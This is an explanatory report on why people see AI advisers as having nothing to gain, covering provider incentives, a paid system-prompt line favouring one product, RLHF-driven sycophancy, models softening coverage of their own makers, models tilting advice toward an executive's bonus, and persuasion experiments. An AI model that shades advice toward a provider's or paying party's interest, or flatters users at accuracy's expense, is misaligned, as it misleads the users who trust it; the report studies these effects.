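# Perceived disinterestedness of AI advisers and the hidden incentives behind their advice

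## What it means for an adviser to have nothing to gain

People who take advice usually weigh how much the adviser knows and whether the adviser profits when others follow the advice. In this report, an adviser is any person or system whose recommendation someone uses to make a decision, such as a mortgage broker or an AI chatbot. Economists and psychologists have studied for decades how profit motives affect human advisers, mainly in finance, medicine and sales. A language model earns no salary or commission, but its provider, the organization that trains or runs it, is usually a business and may make money from subscriptions, advertising or the purchases that follow a recommendation.

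Suppose a woman is choosing between two vacuum cleaners, A and B. A shop clerk recommends A, but she suspects a commission, so she asks a chatbot, which also recommends A. This convinces her, because she assumes a chatbot has no stake in what she buys. In fact, the clerk earns a flat wage and simply thought A was the better machine. The maker of A has paid the chatbot's provider to add a line favouring A to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message. The woman was wrong about which recommendation to discount. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers nearly the same arrangement, in which a platform instructs an AI agent to favour certain sellers even when they are more expensive, and treats it as a violation of the loyalty that agents legally owe to the people they act for.

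### Conflicts of interest, motives and competence

An adviser has a conflict of interest when it, or whoever controls it, stands to gain from advice that is not best for the person advised. In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence decisions about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. A doctor paid by a drug company therefore has a conflict even if every prescription is sound. The definition doesn't depend on bad advice, partly because patients cannot inspect a doctor's motives, and partly because small gifts may sway a doctor's decisions, perhaps without the doctor noticing.

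Perceived disinterestedness is a user's belief that the adviser gains nothing from what the user decides. An adviser is actually disinterested when neither it nor anyone who controls it gains from one decision over another. The vacuum cleaner case shows that users can mistake an interested adviser for a disinterested one, or the reverse. The National Academies caution against contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, since the contrast suggests that no conflict exists until someone gives in to temptation. The distinction here is different, because a user can be wrong about who gains whether or not anyone gives in.

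Motive trust is reliance on an adviser's aims rather than its competence. Researchers measure it with questionnaire items, such as whether the adviser "was loyal to me and had motives that were in my best interest" (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026). In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between "competence trust" and "alignment trust", and add that a user may place either kind in the assistant or in its developer. In their example, a user regards an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, when by design it tends to pick hotels and airlines that have paid for access to her. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because it has no motives or commitments to betray. Gabriel and colleagues reply that people may still experience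 the relationship as one of trust, and that trust in a machine can derive from trust in the people who built it. If it does, the user is also relying on those people's incentives.

Experiments support treating an adviser's motives and competence as separate. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value used cars using estimates from sources who varied independently in mechanical expertise and in bias, with some being friends of the buyer and others friends of the seller. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, had 152 students estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as rock climbing, using figures from two advisers. One adviser was consistently more accurate, and each either shared the student's answers to five questions about values or gave the opposite answers. Students relied more on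 the accurate adviser and more on the one who shared their values, and the two effects did not interact. However, shared values are only a rough proxy for honest motives, and nobody in the experiment was taking money, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't show how much people discount advice from an adviser who profits.

Disinterestedness is also different from neutrality, which means not taking sides. A consumer magazine that accepts no advertising can be disinterested and still call a product a waste of money. A broker who earns the same fee on two products can present both evenly but never mention that the customer needs neither. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) uses "neutrality" for technology that does not serve its maker's goals beyond the mutually beneficial relationship with the user, which is closer to disinterestedness than to balance. Disinterestedness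 does not imply accuracy either. A neighbour with nothing to gain may know nothing about vacuum cleaners, and the maker that pays for recommendations may also make the better one. Nor does it imply goodwill, since an adviser with no reason to mislead may also have no reason to make an effort.

### Three senses in which an AI could have an interest

In the plainest sense, an adviser has nothing to gain if what the user does leaves it neither better nor worse off. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) observe that an AI, unlike a doctor or lawyer, presumably has no interests such as salary or pride, and argue that it could therefore be more loyal than a human professional. They leave open whether future systems could have interests. But their argument is about what a well-designed assistant could be, and they open the paper by warning that many AI systems have conflicts of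 interest that benefit their creators or funders.

That stake belongs to the provider, and the model only has to follow instructions to serve it, as the line in the system prompt shows. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested a related effect inside organisations by asking eight frontier models, across 5,757 trials, whether a fictional company should make investments that cost money up front and paid off later. The models had no bonus to collect, but the chief executive they reported to did, and their recommendations shifted to suit that executive's personal incentives, even at the company's expense. These recommendations often read as objective business advice.

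The remaining sense is a trained tendency to give a certain kind of advice because that kind scored well in training. A developer first trains a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but not the manner of an assistant. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. In a common version, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)), so a lead of one point corresponds to about 73%. The developer then repeatedly adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), strengthens whatever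 raters reward, including agreement if they prefer it as well as accuracy. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, as a systematic product of this method that arises whatever the developer's source of revenue.

A model can have a trained tendency that nobody profits from, and a provider can act on its own interest without training the model to do so. The tendency and the interest can also merge. Lange points out that a financial adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, so a firm can in principle separate them. When a provider tunes a model towards a measure of engagement, the provider's interest is part of the target that shaped the answers, and it is hard to separate from them with current methods.

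It can be hard to tell from the outside which sense applies. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourably each model discussed them. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more gently than those of other companies, but the study found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The estimate for xAI was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total favour to its own company and total disfavour to the rest. The study does not establish whether the developers intended this, caused it by accident or had no hand in it. The bias showed up only in a large statistical comparison, so a user could not detect it from a single conversation. Published principles do not settle the matter either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have relevant ones and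 models from both companies showed the bias. OpenAI's Model Spec, in the passage that Finke and Casper quote, forbids the assistant to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", which most naturally reads as a rule about the model's own stake. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models addresses the provider's stake and expresses the wish that Claude not "privilege Anthropic's interests".

### Some hard cases

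A vending machine has no stake in what anyone buys, but its owner does and may put the most profitable drinks at eye level. Hardly anybody trusts the machine more for having no stake, because buyers see it as the owner's equipment. Having no stake of one's own is very common, and is true of every signpost and price list.

The salaried clerk is less clearly disinterested than the opening example suggested. She earns no commission, but she wants to keep her job, and the shop may have taught her to show customers its own brand first. If the shop makes the same margin on A and B, neither she nor her employer has a reason to prefer one to the other, though both have a reason to want the customer to buy something. Disinterestedness is relative to a choice, so she can be disinterested about which vacuum cleaner to buy and still be conflicted about whether the old one needs replacing.

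The provider of an assistant sold by subscription may also gain nothing from recommending A over B. It has a reason to make the assistant useful, since dissatisfied users cancel, but it also gains from renewals. Lange argues that feedback tracking a user's benefit creates no conflict, that satisfaction scores are an imperfect proxy for that benefit, and that the conflict proper begins with retention or revenue figures. The provider's stake is easier to see when the question is about the provider itself. In one answer that Finke and Casper print, Claude Opus 4.7 responds to a story about a customer who waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and its advice includes keeping the subscription. They chose the example because it was unusually favourable, so it illustrates the conflict but doesn't show how often such answers occur.

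A free assistant funded by advertisers has the most direct conflict of interest of the four, because its provider may gain both from particular purchases and from time spent in the conversation. The provider might still keep advertisers from influencing the answers at all. The answers might then be unbiased, but the provider would still have a conflict of interest in the sense used in medicine and trusteeship. Users would need evidence that advertisers have no influence, and the fact that the model itself can't make money doesn't provide it.

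### What a hidden payment does to the value of advice

A small calculation shows how much a possible payment to the adviser should lower a buyer's confidence in the advice. Products A and B are equally likely to be the better one for her. An honest adviser identifies the better product 80% of the time. With probability q, the maker of A has paid for the advice, and the adviser recommends A regardless of which product is better.

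Take 1,000 buyers and let q be 0.5. In 500 conversations there is a payment, so all 500 buyers hear "A", and for 250 of them A really is better. The other 500 get honest advice: 250 hear "A", which is right for 200, and 250 hear "B", which is also right for 200. In total 750 buyers hear "A" and it is right for 450 of them, or 60%. In general, the chance that A is better once the adviser has said "A" is

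[q + 0.8(1 − q)] / [1 + q].

| Chance of a payment (q) | A is better, after "A" | B is better, after "B" | Overconfidence after "A" if the buyer assumes q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 74.5% | 80% | 5.5 points |
| 0.25 | 68% | 80% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 51.6% | 80% | 28.4 points |

The formula gives the same answer whether the maker of A pays a clerk, the clerk's employer or the company behind a chatbot, because it depends only on how often the advice would have been "A" regardless of the facts. So the statement "the model itself gains nothing" can be true and still give no reason to trust the model's advice. It rules out only one of the ways a payment could bias that advice.

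The more knowledgeable an adviser is thought to be, the more a mistake about the adviser's motives distorts the buyer's confidence. If the honest adviser were right 95% of the time, a buyer who heard "A" at q = 0.5 should be 65% confident, but one who assumed no payment would be 95% confident. The error would grow from 20 points to 30.

If the machines cost the same, the buyer should still choose A, since it has a 60% chance of being the right one. She can be harmed when A costs more. Suppose the right machine is worth £100 more to her than the wrong one. At 80% confidence she should pay up to £60 extra for A, and at 60% only £20, so her unwarranted confidence is worth up to £40 to the seller. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) reaches a similar result in a fuller model of brokers. In that model, when customers do not suspect the conflict of interest, product makers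 raise both prices and commissions, and customers pay no direct fee for the advice. A free assistant could fit that description, although many things are free for other reasons.

An adviser paid by A's maker never says "B", so a buyer who hears "B" knows that the advice is honest and has an 80% chance of being right, however likely a payment was. More generally, advice against the adviser's apparent interest remains credible. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, derive a similar result for investors who are unsure of an analyst's incentives. They find that, under certain conditions, an honest analyst can credibly pass on bad news about a stock, but never good news. The buyer can draw this conclusion only by knowing which product a payment would favour. If the buyer knows only that some seller may have paid, and A's maker and B's are equally likely to be the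 one, then at q = 0.5 either recommendation has a 65% chance of being right and neither is a sign of honesty. Someone consulting a chatbot will often be in that position, whereas a customer in a shop can at least look for the house brand.

Payments seldom control an adviser's recommendations completely. *Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models an adviser who earns a commission on each product but also bears a cost if the customer ends up with the wrong one, through liability, lost reputation or concern for the customer. If the commissions are f(A) and f(B) and that cost is d, the adviser recommends A whenever its chance of being the better match exceeds 1/2 − [f(A) − f(B)]/(2d). Equal commissions give a threshold of one half, which is unbiased advice. If A pays £20 more and a bad match costs the adviser £50, the threshold falls to 30%, so the adviser recommends A even to some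 customers for whom it is probably wrong. Customers still get good advice in obvious cases, but the commissions can change the recommendation in close ones, where customers are least able to notice.

People mistakenly assume q = 0 even when real money is at stake. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, studied trades on the New York Stock Exchange between 1993 and 2002 around the recommendations of brokerage analysts, who have several reasons to be positive. Only 4.5% of the recommendations were negative. Large traders, mostly institutions, did not buy more than usual after a "buy" recommendation and sold after a "hold". Small traders took both recommendations literally. They also reacted no differently when the analyst's firm was underwriting the company's shares, which gave the analyst a stronger reason to praise them. Not knowing which analysts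 had this conflict cannot fully explain small traders' behavior, because an investor who knew only that analysts in general lean positive would have discounted all their recommendations.

### Persuasion knowledge

To set q above zero, buyers need some idea that a payment is possible and what it would be for. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, gave the name "persuasion knowledge" to what people know about others' attempts to persuade them, which they use to spot and resist such attempts. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics, together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve by them. Chen Xing, in *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, explains that the model also includes knowledge about the persuader and about the product, and identifies a "change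 of meaning" as central. Once a customer recognises a remark, such as a car dealer's compliment, as a sales tactic, she responds to it differently.

People do not always use what they know about persuasion. In experiments by Campbell and Kirmani, summarised in Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, a salesperson flattered a customer either before a purchase, when the motive was obvious, or after it. When the motive was obvious, both the customer and an onlooker judged the salesperson less sincere. When it was not, the onlooker still grew suspicious, but the customer, busy with the conversation, was less likely to. People therefore needed either an obvious motive or attention to spare to become suspicious. The woman choosing a vacuum cleaner could see a motive at the shop, where clerks are known to earn commissions, but could see none on the screen at home.

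## Whether people think an AI has motives

A buyer who sees no motive behind a recommendation has no reason to discount it. Researchers in marketing and communication have run many experiments on whether people see weaker motives behind an AI's actions than behind a person's. Typically, they give everyone the same offer or message but tell some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human.

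As the vacuum cleaner example showed, people can believe that an AI has no motives without considering the company behind it. Most of the experiments measure beliefs about the AI itself, but a few show what happens when people do consider the company.

### Good and bad offers

The best-known evidence concerns prices rather than advice. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) compared how consumers responded to AI and human agents whose offers were better or worse than expected. Consumers were more likely to buy and were more satisfied when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI, but they responded more favourably to a better-than-expected offer when it came from a human. Garvey and colleagues explain both results by arguing that people perceive weaker intentions in an AI, so they don't see its bad offers as selfish or its good offers as kind.

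Garvey and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who takes an Uber downtown and finds that the return trip costs three times as much. According to their results, the customer is more willing to pay, and to use Uber again, if an AI makes the offer than if a person does, and Uber collects the same fare either way. Garvey told the University of Kentucky that he wanted to know whether people have a blind spot that lets an AI "get away with an offer that we would not accept from a human". He and his co-authors advise marketers to let an AI deliver bad news such as high prices and cancellations, and they also ask whether it is ethical to get around consumers' resistance this way.

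These consumers were judging offers rather than advice, so they could see the price and only had to decide whether it was fair. Still, the results suggest that people might think an AI adviser has no reason to mislead them and no wish to help them either. That would give them less reason to trust it than to trust a knowledgeable friend.

Lebrun (2025) describes a model in which people imagine hidden drawbacks when they see no sufficient explanation for a generous offer, and become less willing to accept it. For example, people worry less about a cheap airline ticket if it is advertised as having uncomfortable seats. Lebrun suggests that robots may be a special case, because people often see a programmed machine as having no interests of its own.

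Later research supports only half of the pattern that Garvey and colleagues found. Gizem Yalcin Williams and her team at the University of Texas at Austin ran ten studies with more than 5,000 participants, as Digital Journal reported. People were happier to hear good news from a human than from an AI, but they felt the same about bad news from either. Williams's team measured emotions, while Garvey and colleagues measured buying and satisfaction, so a customer could be as annoyed by an AI's high price as by a human's and still be more willing to pay it. Even so, the evidence that people give an AI less credit for kindness is now firmer than the evidence that they suspect it less of selfishness. The second effect is the one that would help a provider with a conflict of interest.

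### Direct ratings of an AI's motives

Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked people to rate motives directly. Some participants read about a company that had appointed a self-learning AI called Evalu8 to check that it followed its own ethical rules, such as a ban on forced labour. Others read that the company had appointed one of its executives. The AI and the executive had the same training and did the same work.

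In the version of the study set in a bank, 299 people rated the checker's ulterior motives on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.02 for the AI and 4.36 for the executive, a gap of 0.89 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. Participants also rated the bank more favorably when it used the AI, at 5.24 on average against 4.21, and the lower ratings of ulterior motives statistically accounted for part of that difference.

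The scenario may have produced some of this gap. Participants read that the bank paid its executives according to profit, so the executive had a stated reason to overlook violations and the AI had none. Participants who rated the executive's motives as worse were reading the text correctly. Their better opinion of the bank when it used the AI is more revealing, because its executives still earned more when profits rose and were presumably the people who would choose and configure the AI.

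In another experiment, with 601 people, half of the participants read that the checker, either an AI or an executive, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. This raised the average rating of the AI's ulterior motives from 2.89 to 4.84, above the midpoint of the scale, and the executive's from 3.64 to 5.34. Participants therefore thought an AI could have ulterior motives. Marketing Science Institute's *Can Robots Persuade People to Buy Products?* says that people perceive no autonomous goals, free will or intentionality in artificial agents. The ratings fit a weaker claim, that people assume an AI has few ulterior motives until they learn otherwise.

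Nyilasy and colleagues had also expected the bad record to remove the AI's advantage in people's willingness to buy the company's shoes. That advantage was small to begin with, at 0.32 points on the seven-point scale, and only fell to 0.30 when the checker had a bad record. They attribute the remaining advantage to a deep-seated belief that humans are more prone to ulterior motives, and participants did still rate the executive's motives as worse. But people may also expect software to apply rules more consistently than an executive does, which would favour the AI whatever they thought of its motives.

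In a final experiment, 302 people compared the two candidates directly on a slider from 0 (a human would produce more ethical outcomes) to 100 (an AI would). The average answer was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be. Asked to explain their answers, 35% of the people considering the enforcement job mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering the rule-making job. This is evidence, as Nyilasy and colleagues argue, that people accept AI in the enforcement role. But even there the average answer did not favour the AI, and most participants did not mention its motives, although the scenario had described the profits a company could make by cheating. Giving advice usually involves judging what would suit a particular person, which is closer to making rules than to enforcing them, so the 18%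 may be the better guide to how readily people think of an AI adviser as free of motives.

### When the AI is selling something

An obvious sales pitch normally activates persuasion knowledge, so it is a hard test of whether people think AI has no motives. In *Something Smells Fishy*, Hwang, Lee and Yoon (2025) ran five experiments on such pitches and found that consumers considered messages from AI sales assistants more credible than messages from human ones. Consumers were less suspicious of the AI because they believed it was less likely to have hidden motives, even though they could see the attempt to sell in both cases.

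The difference shrank when Hwang and colleagues associated the AI assistant with company-specific information. They attribute this to consumers thinking about the company and what it might be hiding. The AI was a company's sales tool either way, so the information mainly drew consumers' attention to something they could have worked out themselves.

A humanlike appearance can also make people attribute intentions to a machine. Garvey and colleagues found that consumers responded more favourably to a better-than-expected offer from an AI agent when it looked more human, for example when it was a robot with a face and a human body shape. They perceived stronger intentions in the more humanlike agent, so they gave it more of the credit that a person would have received.

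The same attribution can count against a robot that is trying to sell something. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (Lee and Yi, 2025) reports five experiments on how shoppers respond to human and robot salesclerks. Shoppers judged humanlike robots less sincere when the robots were trying to persuade them, and this affected the shoppers' attitudes and behaviour. The two results are compatible, because if a face makes people look for an intention, they will probably find kindness behind a discount and self-interest behind a sales pitch. It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. A chatbot has no body, but it writes in the first person and may have a name and a voice. Those features could make people look for intentions, or they could merely make the conversation pleasant.

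Openly stating a profit motive may put an AI at a disadvantage to a human adviser, not just remove its advantage. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, summarises research by Farmer and Harding in which explicit signs of a profit motive could lower what people would pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to products recommended by a human. He also cites work by Yang and colleagues on the commercial penalty for an AI agent that people perceive as pursuing profit single-mindedly. That perception might explain Farmer and Harding's result. A salesperson on commission may also like the customer or worry about her reputation, while an AI built to sell may seem to have no other aim. The result seems at odds with the shoe experiment, in which the AI kept its small advantage even with a record of putting money first, but checking a company's ethics is a very different job from selling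 its products. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that monitors how AI assistants mention brands, also gives the Farmer and Harding result only a sentence.

### The machine heuristic

Many researchers explain these results with the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. Someone notices that a machine produced a statement, recalls a general belief that machines follow rules and have no feelings or personal interests, and accepts the statement without examining it closely. The shortcut works only if the person holds this belief and something brings it to mind.

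Researchers measure the heuristic by asking people how far they agree with general statements about machines, such as that machines are unbiased, and combining the answers into a score. They can compare that score with each person's rating of a particular source. A high score may reflect trust in a machine's competence as much as trust in its motives. A person might call a chatbot objective because she thinks it has read everything, has no opinions or earns nothing from her, and only the last of these reasons is perceived disinterestedness.

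In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) ran an experiment with 233 people and measured how strongly each endorsed the machine heuristic. Each participant read an accurate or inaccurate tweet from a profile labelled as a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants with higher heuristic scores rated the source as more credible, more objective and less biased. The label had no significant effect in the sample as a whole. An unplanned analysis found an effect only among people with high scores.

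These results suggest that the belief varies a good deal between people and that telling them a source is an AI may not be enough to trigger it. Jung and colleagues propose that people still recognise the label but that it no longer changes their evaluations consistently. However, fewer than 120 people read each kind of profile, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The score also predicted ratings across the whole sample, about half of whom had read a tweet from a human. A belief about machines should not make a human journalist seem more objective, so the score may partly reflect a general readiness to believe what one reads.

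An average difference of zero in trust can also hide strong, opposing opinions. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes a study in which 291 people in the United States saw headlines in simulated social media posts, with labels showing that either an AI or a human had checked them. Participants trusted the two kinds of fact-checker about equally. They assumed the AI was objective and accurate but distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and these views offset each other. They preferred the AI for scanning posts for suspicious wording and humans for piecing together evidence from several sources. Mengqi Liao, the study's first author, thinks this explains why experiments that only measure which source people trust more have produced such inconsistent results.

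Someone could likewise think that a chatbot is less biased than a financial adviser and still prefer the adviser because she doubts that the chatbot understands her situation. Her preference then wouldn't show whether she had considered the chatbot provider's interests.

### What people hear about a system and who runs it

People's beliefs about a chatbot's motives can depend on what they hear before using it. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* describes an MIT Media Lab experiment in which participants all used the same mental health chatbot, based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Beforehand, researchers told some participants that the chatbot was caring, some that it had no motives, and some that it would try to manipulate them into buying its service. Afterward, most people in the "caring" group thought it was caring, and people in the "no motives" group thought it had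 none. But only 24% of those told that it was manipulative saw it as malicious.

People seem easier to persuade that a chatbot means well than that it means harm. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, suggests that people are generally biased towards the positive, or that they want to judge the chatbot for themselves. The wording may matter too, since a user could believe that a chatbot wants to sell her a subscription without considering that malicious. Conversations in the "manipulative" group did become more negative, so the warning had some effect. The "caring" group also found the chatbot more trustworthy and more effective than the "no motives" group did. A provider that wants trust therefore has a reason to describe its assistant as caring rather than neutral, and users seem inclined to accept that description, at least in the single sessions this study covered.

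People can also notice a bias in an AI and trust it anyway. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a charitable donation with either a language model or another person. On average, they judged the model both more trustworthy and more sycophantic than the human adviser. Flattery can benefit a provider by bringing users back, but these participants apparently did not see it as a sign of a worrying motive.

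Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, surveyed 48 people in April 2025 about adverts in chatbots' answers. More than half expected to see them within a year, but only 4.2% rated them acceptable and 64.6% rated them unacceptable. When participants described their concerns in their own words, more than 37.5% of the responses mentioned trust and objectivity. One participant wrote about hidden adverts that "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence". The survey is very small, and because it asked about adverts directly, it can't show how often users think about them unprompted. It does show that people readily connect a chatbot's objectivity with its funding once the subject comes up. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that information about the company reduced the AI's advantage.

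If users do think about who runs a chatbot, they should trust it more when its operator has less to gain. For *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and employees of a German university that offers its own chatbot. The 116 people who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT reported more trust, better privacy and fewer hallucinations (plausible but false statements) with the university's version. Hannig and colleagues had predicted the difference in trust, partly because they thought users would probably see the university as benevolent, with little financial or marketing motive.

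The comparison is consistent with that prediction, but users had other good reasons to trust the university's chatbot. It carried a familiar logo, came with a human contact for help and did not use people's chats to train models. The survey asked about trust and privacy rather than what users thought either operator stood to gain. Outside companies train the models behind chatbots of this kind, and the university mostly changed what users see on the screen, so users may have trusted its name without considering whose model was producing the answers. The operator's interest also seems to affect what people do less than what they report. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that a chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest steered investment choices as much as a neutral one.

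### Where the belief appears

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from which humans they compared the AI with. The AI seemed less self-interested than a salesperson or an executive whose pay depended on profit, but it had no overall advantage over a journalist or a fact-checker, who don't obviously profit from what a reader believes. Part of the effect may therefore be suspicion of certain humans that doesn't extend to AI. By this reasoning, a chatbot should gain most in fields where people already distrust advisers' motives, such as retail sales and finance, and least where they see the human adviser as a disinterested professional.

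People who are not enthusiastic about AI can also hold this belief. Nyilasy and colleagues repeated their experiment with 396 undergraduates in Australia, and the students were more willing to buy milk and T-shirts when an AI rather than a human checked the producer's labour practices. The gap was 0.50 points on a seven-point scale for milk and 0.38 for T-shirts, and the effect remained after controlling for the students' general attitudes to AI. Attitudes mattered more in the slider experiment, where people who felt more positive about AI also favoured it more for the job (a correlation of 0.41). Among the readers of tweets, the AI label made a difference only for those who strongly believed that machines are objective.

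People are less likely to see an AI as disinterested when something draws attention to a company's interest, as information about the seller did in the sales experiments, or when a robot that looks human tries to sell something. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy may encounter neither cue. She sees no salesperson or seller's name, and she is comparing the chatbot with a clerk on commission. Consumers were least suspicious of an AI in similar conditions.

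## How much the belief adds to trust and persuasion

People can believe that an AI has no motives without acting any differently because of it. The worry that perceived disinterestedness inflates trust depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Users think that an AI adviser gains nothing from what they decide.
2. This belief makes them trust the adviser more.
3. Because they trust it more, they follow its advice more.
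4. Somebody's interest, usually the provider's, does in fact shape the advice.

If all four premises are true, users follow biased advice more than they would if they knew who gained from it. The experiments with salespeople and executives mostly test whether users hold the belief. Persuasion experiments can test the middle two premises, that the belief raises trust and that the extra trust changes what people do.

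A biased chatbot may be a problem for users even if believing it is disinterested doesn't make them easier to persuade. It might persuade them simply because it argues well, in which case they would follow its advice just as much if they knew about the bias. Correcting their beliefs about its motives would then do little to protect them.

### Openness to opposing views

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, found that people are more willing to listen to an opposing argument when they think it comes from an AI. In four experiments with 2,116 people, participants read an argument against their own position on an issue such as universal healthcare or gun control. Everyone in an experiment read the same text, but some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from a person. In two of the experiments, the AI was ChatGPT and the person was either another participant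 or a healthcare expert. The average ratings were as follows.

| Rating of the source | ChatGPT (first experiment) | Another participant | ChatGPT (second experiment) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

People thought the expert was much more intent on persuading them than the other participant was, while their ratings of ChatGPT hardly changed. The size of the AI's advantage therefore depended on which human it was compared with, as in the research on sales and finance. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's largest advantage was in how informative it seemed, which is a matter of competence rather than motive.

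In the other two experiments, which compared an AI with a social media influencer and with an advocacy group, participants were more receptive to the AI's message and more willing to share it. In the influencer experiment, the ratings of bias, informativeness and persuasive intent together accounted statistically for the difference. Tormala gave the same three reasons in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, saying that "people believe AI has no persuasive intent, is not inherently biased", and has a wealth of information.

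These results support the premise that seeming disinterested makes people more open to an adviser. They provide less support for the premise that people then follow the advice, because people can be willing to listen without changing their minds, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary. People also had good reason to be wary of influencers and advocacy groups, which exist largely to persuade.

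### Taking the appearance of neutrality away

Another approach is to make an AI seem less neutral and measure how much less persuasive it becomes. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus of academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is good for the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without deception.

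Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read a similar text with added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats, for example, and Democrats learned of his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. They also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

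On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one. The strongest warning therefore cut persuasion by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. Among people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken belief, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning and 22.1% did so with the strongest one. People who read that warning wrote more and argued back more than the control group, so they hadn't lost interest in the conversation.

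This is good evidence that seeming neutral helps an AI persuade, at least in politics, but it doesn't show that perceived neutrality accounts for 28% of ChatGPT's influence. The warning may have made ChatGPT look like an opponent rather than just a biased source, which would make the figure too high. It may also be too low, since 20% to 24% of participants could not correctly say afterwards which bias, if any, they had read about.

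The experiment also manipulated political bias, not commercial interest. People who learn that a source favours the other party often argue back to defend their political identity. Learning that a source earns a commission doesn't threaten anyone's identity, so it may provoke less resistance. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that claims of partisan bias may matter less for non-political topics such as career advice.

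The milder warning about training data alone cut persuasion by 23%, so the facts about Altman seem to have added little, although they concerned the people behind the model. The general warning had no detectable effect; in the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), the difference from no warning was 0.03 points on the same scale, with a standard error of 0.09. Perhaps the general warning told people nothing they didn't already know. But a buyer who knows that one of two makers may have paid for a recommendation, but not which one, should still discount it somewhat. These results suggest that many people discount an adviser only when they know which way it leans.

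### Changing only the label

If people are persuaded by an AI because they think it has no agenda, its arguments should be less persuasive when people think a human wrote them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and then discussed it with a language model that argued against it. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the drops did not differ significantly between the AI and "expert" groups.

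Not everyone believed the deception. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner as if it were human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the AI persuaded people with facts and evidence rather than by seeming impartial.

*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes a similar experiment on false political beliefs, in which everyone talked to ChatGPT but some thought they were talking to a human expert or a layperson. The expert label increased persuasion, but the ChatGPT label didn't. Goel and her colleagues found little evidence that ChatGPT persuades people because they see it as unusually knowledgeable or neutral.

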